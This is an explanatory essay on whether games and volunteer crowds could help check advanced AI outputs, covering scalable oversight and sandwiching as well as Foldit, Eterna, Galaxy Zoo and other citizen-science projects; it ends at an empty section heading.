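# Can games and untrained crowds help oversee advanced AI outputs?

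## What would untrained players do if they oversaw an AI?

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system produces or does, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Specialists usually do this work, such as programmers who read code before a company uses it. One proposal to get more checkers is to recruit many people without specialist training, perhaps through online games. This has a precedent in science, where players and volunteers have folded proteins, sorted photographs of galaxies and traced neurons through images of brain tissue since about 2008. Whether a similar approach could work for AI depends on what the participants would have to do and why specialists cannot do it all themselves.

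### Why checking is the slow step

By late 2026, AI systems produce some kinds of work faster than qualified people can read it. Mathematics is the clearest example. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. But the day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood more than a very few of the proofs, if any. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on one of the solved problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, told him that nobody could read the paper without help from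 an AI.

Computers do part of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a machine can verify every step of a proof. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a rate of repair that Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are more pessimistic about the whole release. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it. They now expect that there will be too little human attention to sort good manuscripts from bad. A Lean certificate settles whether the steps of a proof follow from one another, so the shortage they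 describe is mainly one of understanding.

The AI system Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, and Anthropic says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also mentions a single change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Anyone checking that night's work would have a long record of actions to review as well as the finished code.

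How people respond to the extra code seems to vary with the setting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a program, normally subject to approval) that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Some 61% had no recorded review. AI systems alone reviewed 59% of the rest, and humans alone reviewed 10%. The 61% figure is weak evidence that AI-written code gets less review, because in projects that received changes from both humans and AI agents, 29% of the agents' changes and 35% of the humans' went without review. But among the changes that were reviewed in those projects, humans were the only reviewers for 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans', and about a quarter of the human comments on AI changes were instructions to an AI agent.

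Companies seem to review code more closely when AI helps write it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that review became the bottleneck once agents arrived. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports from a November update covering 655 firms that lines of code rose 44% and the time from submission to approval rose 56%, while bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for the analytics service behind these data are probably more disciplined than most. People who already knew the code did about 83% of the reviews, which matters for any plan to bring in outsiders.

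*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. With that elasticity, the textbook constant-elasticity formula with equal weight on both inputs (an illustration, not the paper's estimate) implies that adding unlimited AI effort to a fixed amount of human effort would raise output by only about 26%. More human checking would be very valuable under such conditions, provided the new checkers could do it.

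### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching test

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. The supervision may consist of labels, scores used in training, or written criticism. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, add that a method should keep working after AI systems reach broadly human-level performance. One candidate is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between the answers. In another, a model points out possible flaws in an answer and a person decides whether they are real.

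Such methods are hard to test, because if nobody can tell whether the AI's answer is right, nobody can tell whether the oversight worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, known as sandwiching. Experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than a group of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Once the participants are satisfied, the experts grade the result. If it falls short, the experimenters revise the method and try again.

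Cotra uses medical advice as an example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician could read, along with plenty of outdated and debunked material. A group of people with no medical training tries to get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book, and clinicians judge at the end whether they succeeded. The aim is to find a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, because outside the laboratory there may be no one available to check their results.

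Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of expert graders, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. With the model's help, participants scored higher than either they or the model did alone, though they still made many mistakes. Each of the two tasks had five paid participants, and on each the researchers excluded one person from the results for doing too well unaided. The excluded participants scored 84% on exam questions and 89% on a timed reading test, compared with 57% and 49% for the other four on each task. A sandwiching experiment needs participants who lack what the model can supply, but the organizers of an open game would want such people.

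Sandwiching also needs graders who are more capable than the model. Few or no people meet that requirement for a proof like that of the Unique Games Conjecture, which a leading specialist could not read without an AI's help. For such proofs, success on exam questions is evidence only by analogy, and the analogy weakens as the model's ability approaches that of its human graders.

### Players, volunteers and paid workers

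In this field, a crowd is a large group of people whom a project recruits openly, without requiring expertise. A non-expert is someone with no professional training in the subject they are judging. Non-experts may still be highly skilled at the task, as someone without a biology degree can be after years of playing a biology game.

A game with a purpose produces useful work as a by-product of play. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn popularized the term. In his ESP Game, two strangers saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word. The matching word then became a label for the picture, so players could label pictures without caring about the labels.

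Volunteers usually do care about the work. They know they are helping astronomers or historians, and many volunteer projects have no points or levels. Workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk instead earn a small sum for each item they complete, whether or not they find it interesting.

These motives affect quality in different ways. Players try to raise their score, so the designer has to make sure that a high score reflects useful work. Volunteers tend to leave when the material is dull, and much AI output is dull. Paid workers will take dull material, but a fixed price per item rewards speed over care. An experiment with paid judges is therefore only indirect evidence about a game. In the first sandwiching experiment, the company Surge AI selected, trained and paid the participants, whereas anyone can sign up on an open website.

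### Three jobs for a crowd

A project can ask a crowd to search, to label or to judge.

In a search task, people look for solutions that a machine scores. In Foldit, a game from 2008, players bend a protein on the screen and the program immediately scores its shape. Nobody has to trust the players, because only the best solutions count and the failures do no harm. If one player in a thousand can find a good answer and 5,000 try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%.

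In labeling tasks, people report what they can perceive. In Galaxy Zoo, a website that opened in 2007, volunteers look at a photograph of a galaxy and say, for example, whether it has spiral arms. No machine scores the answers, so the project shows each photograph to many people and combines their answers by vote. Voting helps when most people see the picture correctly and their mistakes don't all fall on the same pictures.

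Judging means deciding whether a claim is right when there is no score or known answer. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a small example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In the formal version, the constant c may differ from one packing to the next, but the intended statement requires the same constant for all of them. The machine's check of the proof cannot reveal this mismatch, so someone has to read the statement and judge whether it means what mathematicians meant.

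Even when that reading is short, a stranger may not be able to do it. Kallel and El Louadi measured an earlier OpenAI release, of ten results in August 2026. The machine-checked proofs filled 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that a human needed to audit filled 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. One disputed statement ran to 223 lines. But the statement files also introduced 218 definitions, each of which an auditor must compare with its standard meaning. The disputed statement calls for a specialist in a branch of analysis who also reads Lean fluently, and dividing its lines among volunteers would not supply that expertise.

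They go further and claim that no machine can ever take over this comparison. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question requires a formal version of the question. Someone must then check whether that version is faithful, and so on until a human decides. The argument shows that no formal proof can settle the match. It doesn't rule out that an AI system could make the same informal judgment as the specialist, and the August repository's own records describe the work as reviewed by AI agents.

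Most oversight of advanced AI resembles judging. If a machine can already score an output, developers can use that score to train or filter the system and have little need for a crowd. People are left with the questions that have no score, such as whether a change to a program is safe or whether an agent did what its user wanted. Votes are weaker protection here than in labeling, because a wrong but plausible argument can mislead most voters in the same way. Even a correct verdict may rest on a mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which an argument gives the right verdict on a computer program but misidentifies the error. A judge who rejects bad work for the wrong reason may well miss other errors later.

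Most successful games involved only searching or labeling, because players need quick feedback, and that requires a rule for telling good moves from bad ones. The ESP Game could use agreement between strangers as its rule because two people looking at a picture of a dog will usually type "dog". That rule wouldn't work for a proof in operator algebra, where two untrained players would have no obvious answer to agree on. Some oversight tasks can be done as searches or labeling. For example, a player can search for an input that crashes a program, and the computer can confirm the crash. Much of the case for oversight games therefore depends on how many judgments can be turned into searches or labels without leaving out what needed judging.

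### What would count as a contribution

The fair comparison for a crowd is what existing expert and AI reviewers achieve alone or together, because beating one unaided layperson doesn't show that the crowd is useful. A crowd contributes if adding it to those reviewers improves accuracy, lowers cost or makes the review more independent.

Any measure of accuracy has to include whether the crowd finds the actual flaw, for the reason Recchia and colleagues give. It also has to count false alarms, because every sound proof or program that a crowd wrongly rejects goes back to the experts, whose time was already scarce. Cost has to include building the game, recruiting the players and paying specialists to prepare questions with known answers. When a mathematical result costs perhaps a few hundred dollars to generate, a check that costs thousands will reach only a small share of the output.

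Independence means that the crowd's mistakes are unrelated to those of the other checkers, and it can make even a mediocre checker valuable. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 5% of serious flaws and a crowd misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 2% of the flaws. If the participants simply ask the same AI what to think, both miss 5%, and the crowd has added nothing. Even specialists can be tempted to ask an AI. Moshkovitz asked an AI model to piece together the key claims of the Unique Games paper, and Kallel and El Louadi report that some people in the dispute over the August statement decided who was right by asking a language model.

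## What did protein-folding players achieve, and what happened when AI learned to fold proteins?

Foldit is the usual example of untrained people doing hard scientific work through a game. It deals with proteins, which are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape used to take a great deal of laboratory work. *AlphaFold AI Program Reshapes Research* (Bever, 2026) describes how scientists typically had to get cells to make large amounts of one protein, purify it and then turn it into a crystal.

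Computers could in principle predict a protein's shape, because the natural shape almost always has the lowest energy. But even a small protein can bend and turn in around 1,000 independent ways, so no program can try every shape. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed a program called Rosetta to search for low-energy shapes. Volunteers ran it on their home computers, where a screen saver showed the protein folding. Baker recalls in the interview *Protein designer David Baker* that some volunteers wrote in to say they could do better than the computer. In response, the laboratory and the university's game researchers released the game Foldit in 2008.

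### How the game works

A Foldit puzzle starts from a protein in a wrong or unfolded shape, and players have a fixed time to improve it. The screen marks likely faults, such as atoms too close together, empty pockets inside the protein, and water-repelling parts exposed to the surrounding water. Players can pull the chain directly, rotate a spiral section (a helix), freeze parts in place, or attach virtual rubber bands that draw two parts together. They can also use simplified versions of Rosetta's methods. "Shake" rearranges the side chains that branch off the main chain, "wiggle" makes small adjustments that lower the energy, and "rebuild" tries new shapes for a short stretch.

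As the shape changes, the program computes its Rosetta energy and shows the negative of it as the score, so lower energy means more points. Players can see whether a move helped without knowing any chemistry. The hard part is that many wrong shapes are local energy minima, where every small change lowers the score even though a much better shape lies further away. To get out of one, players have to accept a worse score for a while.

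Introductory levels teach the tools, and each ends when the player reaches a target score. Players then compete alone or in teams on a leaderboard, and teammates can pass a half-finished protein to one another. Since June 2009, players have been able to save a series of moves as a script, called a recipe, and share it. In the game's early years, few of the top players worked in biochemistry.

### Players against Rosetta

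In 2010 the developers published a blind test with ten puzzles, using protein structures that were not in any public database while the puzzles ran. For each puzzle, they compared the players' best-scoring model with the best-scoring model from a standard Rosetta routine that began from the same shapes. By the developers' count, the players did better on five puzzles and about equally well on three. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its models were still basically wrong.

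The players' widest win over Rosetta came on a puzzle where their model was 1.4 ångströms from the true structure and Rosetta's was 4.5 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, roughly the size of an atom). One strand of the protein had changed places with its neighbor. Swapping them back meant unraveling much of the protein, which made the score worse at first. Rosetta's routine produced some half-swapped shapes but discarded them because of their high energy. The top player kept going despite the worse scores. Only 8% of the players made the swap.

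Ten puzzles are a small sample, and players did less well later that year in a larger test, CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories are about to publish. Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011) report in *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease* that players fell short of the best methods on proteins with known relatives. On proteins without known relatives, players started from models that Rosetta had already optimized with the same energy formula that Foldit uses for its score, so almost any change lowered the score. Most players therefore made only tiny adjustments to models that were wrong to begin with. The organizers tried counting only solutions that differed enough from the starting model, but players still found it hard to improve the score.

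The players did better when they had a partly or nearly correct model to start from. For one target, Rosetta had produced a nearly correct model but ranked it fourth of five. A team called the Void Crushers chose it and improved it into the best prediction any group submitted for that protein. For another target, the CASP organizers had marked some regions as correct. The game's organizers deliberately scrambled the rest, and the same team then produced the top-ranked model. That success depended on experts who already knew which parts were right.

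Experimental data can also help players who are stuck. In *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* (2019), players failed to get close to one protein's true shape when they had only models from prediction programs. They reached it once the researchers added a density map, a blurry three-dimensional image of the protein from an electron microscope.

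### The monkey virus protease

Foldit's most famous result concerns an enzyme from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. The enzyme is a protease, which cuts other proteins. Drug developers study such enzymes because HIV depends on a similar one. Researchers had crystals of the enzyme and good X-ray data but had failed for over a decade to work out its structure.

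X-ray detectors record how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction, but not the timing of the waves (the phase), which is also needed to locate the atoms. A common remedy, molecular replacement, is to estimate the missing phases from a model of a similar protein, but it works only if the model is close enough. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011) explain in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* that known proteases of this kind form pairs, whereas the monkey virus protein had crystallized as a single unit. Its flap, a loop near the active part of the enzyme, also had an unusual shape. The researchers grew some crystals with an inhibitor, hoping it would make the protein form pairs and match the known models. That failed, as did every available program, including a newer Rosetta method that had solved more than half of comparable cases.

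The scientists then chose this protein for Foldit partly because it was small, with 114 amino acids. They gave players ten rough models from another laboratory technique. All ten scored poorly, so players could make large changes without losing points. Over three weeks, the players generated more than a million models. The crucial ones came from a team called the Contenders. The player spvincent improved the starting model, and grabhorn improved spvincent's version, particularly in the protein's core. Then mimi tucked in a misplaced loop.

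After the puzzle closed, the scientists screened the top-scoring models against the X-ray data. The Contenders' model fitted well enough to supply the missing phases, which no expert or program had managed, and within hours standard software showed that the solution was almost certainly correct. The scientists finished the structure a few days later. Gilski and colleagues describe several rounds of manual rebuilding and automatic refinement, which reduced the mismatch with the data (the R factor) from 0.27 to 0.17. They kept 5% of the measurements out of the refinement to test the result.

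### Recipes and a better enzyme

Players also found general methods. Over three and a half months in 2010, 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes a total of 158,682 times (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011, *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*). They ran the most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, 24,273 times. It repeatedly weakens the repulsion between atoms, which lets the protein pack tightly, and then restores it so that the protein relaxes into a realistic shape. Baker's laboratory had independently developed a very similar method, Fast Relax, but had not yet published it.

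On a benchmark of 6,758 models of 62 proteins, Blue Fuse worked better than the method Rosetta had used since 2002, but not as well as Fast Relax, which could use Rosetta's full toolkit. When the researchers rewrote Fast Relax with only the tools available in Foldit, Blue Fuse worked better than the rewritten version for runs of up to about 200 seconds. Players typically ran Blue Fuse for about two minutes. The researchers found no recipe that produced top models without a person deciding when and where to use it.

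Players next worked on improving an enzyme that Baker's laboratory had designed to speed up a Diels–Alder reaction, a standard way of joining two molecules. The enzyme was weak because the pocket that holds the molecules was too open, and the laboratory could test only about 200 variants at a time. In the first puzzle, players had a week to build a loop to cover the pocket, and they submitted 69,773 designs. The researchers ranked these by energy, inspected the best 50 by eye and chose four for further rounds. An experienced player then selected promising designs from the other players and prepared variants for the laboratory to test.

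Most of the first 36 variants did almost nothing, and the one that worked was about a tenth as efficient as the original enzyme. Testing a further 500 variants of that one gave a ninefold improvement over the original. After a second puzzle, with 109,421 designs, and about 400 more laboratory variants, the best enzyme was more than 18 times as efficient as the original. Almost all the gain came from binding the two molecules more tightly, since the reaction ran no faster once they were in place. The team tested fewer than 1,000 variants in all and published the result in 2012. The players had narrowed an enormous number of possibilities to a few worth testing, but the computed score alone could not have identified the best enzyme.

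Scientific American reported at the time that Foldit had 240,000 registered players, of whom 2,200 (under 1%) had been active in the previous week.

### A contest with crystallographers

*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues, 2016) compared 469 Foldit players with two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automatic programs. The task was to build a model of a yeast protein inside a density map from X-ray data. The human competitors received the same map and had about four weeks.

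A team of Foldit players produced the best structure. It had the fewest atoms in impossible positions, and it fit held-back X-ray data slightly better than the best crystallographer's model. One player made most of the moves, and teammates refined the details.

The players won only after the organizers trimmed their models. Foldit forced players to model the whole protein, including floppy regions where the map showed almost nothing, and at first their models did worse for that reason. The organizers then deleted every part that the better crystallographer had left out. The crystallographers had found those regions the hardest part of the task because they had to decide when the data no longer justified a model. An expert had in effect made that judgment for the players in the winning structure.

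The effort was also very unequal. The crystallographers spent about 8 and 14 hours, while the winning team took about 23 days and the players together produced 900,000 models. The contest shows that players could match experts in quality, but it would be much harder to argue that they did so in less human time.

### When a high score was wrong

When Foldit first displayed density maps, before the contest, it didn't count them in the score, and players ignored them because their usual strategies earned more points. The maps became useful once the developers gave points for matching them.

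A more serious problem, described in *Protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick and Haydon, 2019), appeared when players began to design new proteins from scratch. Koepnick (2019) explains that design suits human creativity because there are more possible backbones (the main chain's path through space) than any computer can list. By 2014 players could design bundles of helices, the easiest kind of protein to design. Rosetta tends to give these bundles better scores than other shapes, so anyone who wanted to stay on the leaderboard had to keep making them, and the designs all looked alike. The high scores were justified because the bundles are very stable, but they discouraged the variety that the researchers wanted.

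The researchers then asked for more complex proteins, which combine helices with flat sheets. Even the best-scoring designs failed to fold properly in the laboratory. The team announced a first round of tests in February 2015, then had no further progress to report for two years. One attempted fix, which compared each design with a huge database of known proteins, slowed the game so much that the developers dropped it. Eventually players noticed a discrepancy in the design tools, which led the researchers to the cause of the failures. Rosetta's energy formula was inaccurate for certain backbones that are rare in nature but that players often tried.

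Even without cheating, thousands of people searching for high scores will tend to find designs that score higher than they should, so the top of the leaderboard will contain more errors than a random sample of designs would. The developers corrected the formula and added tools that steered players toward realistic shapes. According to the review *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, players then made more than ten million models. The researchers tested 146 of the top designs in the laboratory, and 56, or 38%, folded well. They worked out the detailed structures of four, which closely matched the players' models.

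### Eterna and scoring by experiment

Eterna, which opened in 2011, relies more directly on experiments. Its players design RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letters that folds when the letters pair up. *Power to the people* (Rowles, 2013) describes a typical round, in which players receive a target shape and a chain made entirely of the letter A, then change letters until the chain should fold into the target. The game estimates the folding energy as they play, and a laboratory then makes designs and measures what they do.

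Laboratory measurements matter because the estimates are unreliable. *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* (2022) describes a project that collected tens of thousands of designs for RNA switches, which change shape when a particular molecule binds to them. Players could use any method, including their own algorithms. The laboratory tested the designs in bulk on repurposed DNA-sequencing chips, where each switch gave off a fluorescent signal that depended on how well it responded, so the organizers did not need to know how a player had arrived at a design.

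But experiments are slow. In a project to redesign the RNA in ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, lab results arrived months after players submitted their designs. *Community science designed ribosomes with beneficial phenotypes* (2023) reports that the delay made it harder for players to explore different strategies, and that the size of the molecules overwhelmed them. The team had to rebuild parts of the game. Foldit's instant score kept people playing but could be wrong for years. Eterna's measurements were harder to game, but players learned from them much more slowly.

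Eterna players have also helped automate their own work. *EternaBrain* (2019) turned players' moves and strategies into a program that designs RNA automatically. Players and researchers also assembled Eterna100, a set of 100 difficult design puzzles. *DesiRNA* (2025) describes it as a standard test for automatic design programs, with many features known to defeat them. The puzzle set may be the more lasting contribution, because a good collection of hard cases stays useful even when programs beat the people who made it.

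### After AlphaFold

In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the structures in that year's CASP about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) calls AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science up to then. Scientists no longer had much reason to ask players to predict the structures of most ordinary proteins.

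AlphaFold learned from the many protein structures that laboratories had already solved and published, not by playing Foldit or copying its players. This large stock of known answers made it possible to automate protein folding. By the time AlphaFold arrived, Foldit had been moving toward design for years, as the enzyme project and the helix bundles show. The game therefore continued after AlphaFold took over its original task.

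In 2025 Foldit players worked on problems that a prediction from the amino acid sequence doesn't settle, such as correcting published structures. Horowitz and colleagues had noted that about 85% of the crystal structures in the public archive contain detectable errors, and had suggested that players correct them. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) reports on such puzzles. The researchers ran the original model and the players' version through the same automatic refinement program and compared the results on measures such as fit to the X-ray data and clashes between atoms. The program can then select which model to keep.

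Players have also tried drug design. In *Drugit* (2025), they spent ten rounds proposing several thousand small molecules that might attach to a human protein called VHL. Software and a panel of experts narrowed the list, and chemists made and tested the remaining candidates. One molecule attached to the protein, and a crystal structure showed that it did so as the player had intended. A single success after so much filtering is a proof of concept, and experts' time was a large part of the effort.

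Eterna players have meanwhile designed RNA sensors that respond to several inputs at once. *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs* (2025) describes how organizers divided the work into puzzles of increasing difficulty, such as designing a sensor that switches on, or one that switches off, when a particular RNA is present. Here too, players saw imperfect energy estimates, and the laboratory tested their designs.

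By 2026, AI had become a normal tool for protein design as well. From September 28 to October 31, 2026, the testing company Adaptyv and Anthropic ran a free, open competition in which entrants used AI to design possible drugs. The sponsors offered to lab-test more than 5,000 designs. About 30 experienced teams could each reserve up to roughly 15 tests in each of the five challenges, or up to about 2,250 tests across all the teams. Like Foldit, the competition took designs from many people and judged them by experiment, but AI now does much of the searching that players once did by hand.

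### Why nobody had to trust the players

Foldit's organizers could accept work from strangers because they could screen out failures, first with the game's score and then with laboratory tests. The score alone would not have been enough. Of the 146 designs tested in the laboratory for the 2019 study, 90 (62%) did not meet the standard for a well-folded protein.

Foldit is good evidence that outsiders can help with oversight tasks that involve searching, such as looking for an input that crashes a program or a counterexample to a mathematical claim. It provides little evidence about judging tasks, which have neither an instant score nor an experiment to catch errors. If players fail to find a crash, that is also weak evidence that the program is safe, whereas a failed protein design does almost no harm.

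At CASP, players who started from a model that Rosetta had already refined mostly refined it further, even when it was wrong. People who start from an AI system's finished answer could get stuck in a similar way, especially if the game scores them on a measure the AI has already learned to satisfy. A designer might do better to give them raw evidence or a deliberately altered version of the answer, as Foldit's organizers eventually did, although someone has to know which parts to alter.

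The episode with the faulty energy formula is more encouraging for oversight. AI developers also train systems on automatic scores, and those scores have flaws too. An oversight game could ask players to find outputs that score well but are wrong, and Foldit players helped find a flaw of this kind. But they knew from laboratory failures that something was wrong, and finding the cause still took about two years.

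## How good are volunteers at classifying images and searching for solutions?

Organizers of labeling projects check answers mainly by looking at whether volunteers agree, and they compare a sample with experts' answers. These projects have neither Foldit's instant score nor its laboratory tests.

### Galaxy Zoo

Astronomers sort galaxies by shape, and by 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed far too many for a few professionals to sort comfortably by eye. The astronomer Chris Lintott and a small group put the photographs online as Galaxy Zoo. Volunteers decided whether each galaxy was an elliptical (a smooth oval), a spiral or a pair of galaxies merging, and for spirals, which way the arms turned. *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) reports that about 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications in the first phase, and it includes the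 vote counts for 667,945 galaxies.

*Galaxy Zoo* (2018), a study of simulated galaxies, reports that at least 40 volunteers classify each image, and *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014) mentions as many as 80 for many images. With that many votes, astronomers can see how certain an answer is. For example, "spiral" is a safer answer when 38 of 40 volunteers choose it than when 22 do.

*Galaxy Zoo* (2008), the project's first paper, compared the volunteers' answers with three professional data sets and found better than 90% agreement in most cases. For one of those data sets, an astronomer had recorded the direction of the arms in 2,834 spiral galaxies. The volunteers gave the same direction for 99.6% of the spirals that both had classified, and the astronomer was wrong in all ten disagreements. One person classifying thousands of images will make occasional mistakes, but dozens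 of people are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same galaxy.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the volunteers did, because the comparison used a "clean" sample of galaxies on which they largely agreed, which left out 336 of the astronomer's 2,834 galaxies (12%). Agreement also fell on finer questions. In *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013), which covered more detailed features, the volunteers' confident answers matched one expert catalogue for 94.9% of galaxies with a bar (a straight band of stars across the center) and 91.6% of those with a ring. For mergers, they matched the first Galaxy Zoo's results only 63.3% of the time.

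The gap between volunteers and experts was larger on a harder task. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015), volunteers had to work out which galaxy had produced a patch of radio emission, which may lie well away from the galaxy. They agreed with a panel of ten experts on 74 of 100 test images. Most of the disagreements involved images that were complicated or on which the experts agreed among themselves more than the volunteers did. A project could therefore use divided volunteer votes to identify images to send to experts.

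Volunteers also noticed things that nobody had asked them about. They drew attention to a class of small, bright green galaxies, now known as Green Peas, and to a strange glowing cloud called Hanny's Voorwerp. They could report both because they had a place to discuss what they saw, not just a form with fixed answers. An oversight project might benefit from a similar place for discussion, since a list of questions about an AI's output covers only the faults that the project's designers expected.

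### EyeWire

In EyeWire, players trace neurons through electron microscope images of a mouse's retina. Each player receives a small cube of tissue in which part of one neuron is already colored, and colors the rest of that neuron within the cube. Software first divides the image into pieces, so players only decide which pieces belong to the neuron.

Several players color the same cube independently, and the system takes a vote on each piece. Players earn points for agreeing with one another. The combined result was much more accurate than any single player's, because some branches are very thin and even good players lose concentration. At first, 10 to 18 people worked on each cube. Later, EyeWire estimated players' accuracy as they played and assigned cubes accordingly, so each cube needed at most five people.

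The game also gave harder work to its better players. EyeWire wiki's *How to Play* describes ranks and special roles that players can earn. Players had to pass a demanding accuracy test before they could trace starburst amacrine cells, which help the eye detect motion, because the cells' branches are so thin. Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gamers map neural circuit that “sees” motion* reported in 2014 that EyeWire had over 120,000 registered players, of whom 2,183 (less than 2%) had helped trace the starburst cells. Although anyone could play, EyeWire's best-known result came from people it had trained and tested.

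### Puzzles inside commercial games

Most science games attract people who already like science. The company Massively Multiplayer Online Science proposed putting scientific tasks into games that people were playing anyway, and in 2016 Project Discovery brought biological data into the space game EVE Online. Borderlands Science followed in April 2020 as an arcade machine inside the shooting game Borderlands 3.

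The game Borderlands Science helps biologists compare a gene found in many kinds of gut bacteria. Biologists line up the chemical letters of the gene's different versions in columns. Some versions have gained or lost letters during evolution, so the columns match only if gaps go in the right places. Software can then use the alignment to estimate how the bacteria are related. *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game* (Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues, 2024) describes how the alignment task was turned into a puzzle. Each player sees 7 to 20 short stacks of colored bricks and inserts a limited number of gaps to match as many bricks as possible to the guide colors for each row. A simple program plays first, and the player has to beat its score to move on.

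More than four million people finished the tutorial and at least one real puzzle, and by 2024 players had solved over 135 million. The published analysis used about 75 million solutions from roughly the first year, an average of 43 per puzzle. For each puzzle, the researchers discarded the roughly two-thirds of solutions that scored too far below the best or differed too much from most players' solutions. They counted the rest as votes on where the existing alignment, made by a program called PASTA, had gone wrong.

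No one knows the true family tree of these bacteria, so the researchers used a respected published tree as a stand-in. On their combined measure of distance from that tree, where lower is better, the players' alignment scored 48.4. The standard programs PASTA, MUSCLE and MAFFT scored 87.2, 86.1 and 66.4. But a simple greedy algorithm scored 65.0, and post-processing improved PASTA's score to 67.1 without any players. The fairest estimate of the players' contribution is therefore the improvement from about 65 to 48.4, which is still substantial.

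The players' lead was much smaller over SEPP, a method that places new sequences into an existing tree. Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues tested how well each tree separated people by 74 variables covering diet, health and habits. The players' tree gave statistically stronger results on 13 of them and SEPP's on 10. They call the overall improvement limited and regard the two methods as complementary.

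The design of Borderlands Science traded useful work per player for a larger number of players. It needed millions of puzzles, whereas Phylo, an earlier game from the same laboratory, needed only a few hundred to improve a small alignment. An oversight game built into a commercial title would probably involve the same tradeoff, and it would need very large amounts of material suited to short puzzles.

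### Who does the work

Large player counts can be misleading because each person may contribute little time. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) followed seven projects on Zooniverse, a website that hosts volunteer research, for the first 180 days after each project's launch. The 100,386 participants contributed 129,540 hours, an average of about 77 minutes each.

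The most active tenth of participants did between 71% and 88% of the work, depending on the project, and 79% on average. On average, 27% of participants came back for a second day, and the other 73% contributed 15% of the classifications. The top contributors took 14% less time per item on average, but they had usually been no faster on their first day, so they seem to have learned with practice.

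The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, is 0 if everyone contributes the same amount and approaches 1 if one person does everything. It averaged 0.85 in Sauermann and Franzoni's seven projects and ranged from 0.54 to 0.94 across a set of 63 Zooniverse projects. The highest was for Supernova Hunters, where volunteers return each week for newly released images. Projects that give people a reason to come back may come to depend on a small group of regular volunteers.

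The volunteers' labor was still cheap for Zooniverse. Sauermann and Franzoni valued it at $12 an hour, the usual pay of an American student research assistant, for a total of about $1.55 million across the seven projects. The value ranged from about $23,000 for the smallest project to $654,000 for the largest, and activity tended to decline after launch except when publicity brought in new people. Companies that release AI systems on a schedule could not count on having enough volunteers in any given week.

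The volunteers also differ from the general public. *Quantifying online citizen science* (2023) examined more than 14 million accounts over two decades and found that the vast majority of participants had a background in science. Good results from Galaxy Zoo therefore don't show that a random sample of adults would do as well.

Borderlands Science is a partial exception. Its players completed an average of 35 puzzles and a median of 12, compared with 5.7 and two in Phylo. Removing the work of the most active tenth of players lowered the quality measures by 14% more than removing the same amount of data at random. The most active players did somewhat better work, but the result didn't depend on them.

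### The Quantum Moves retraction

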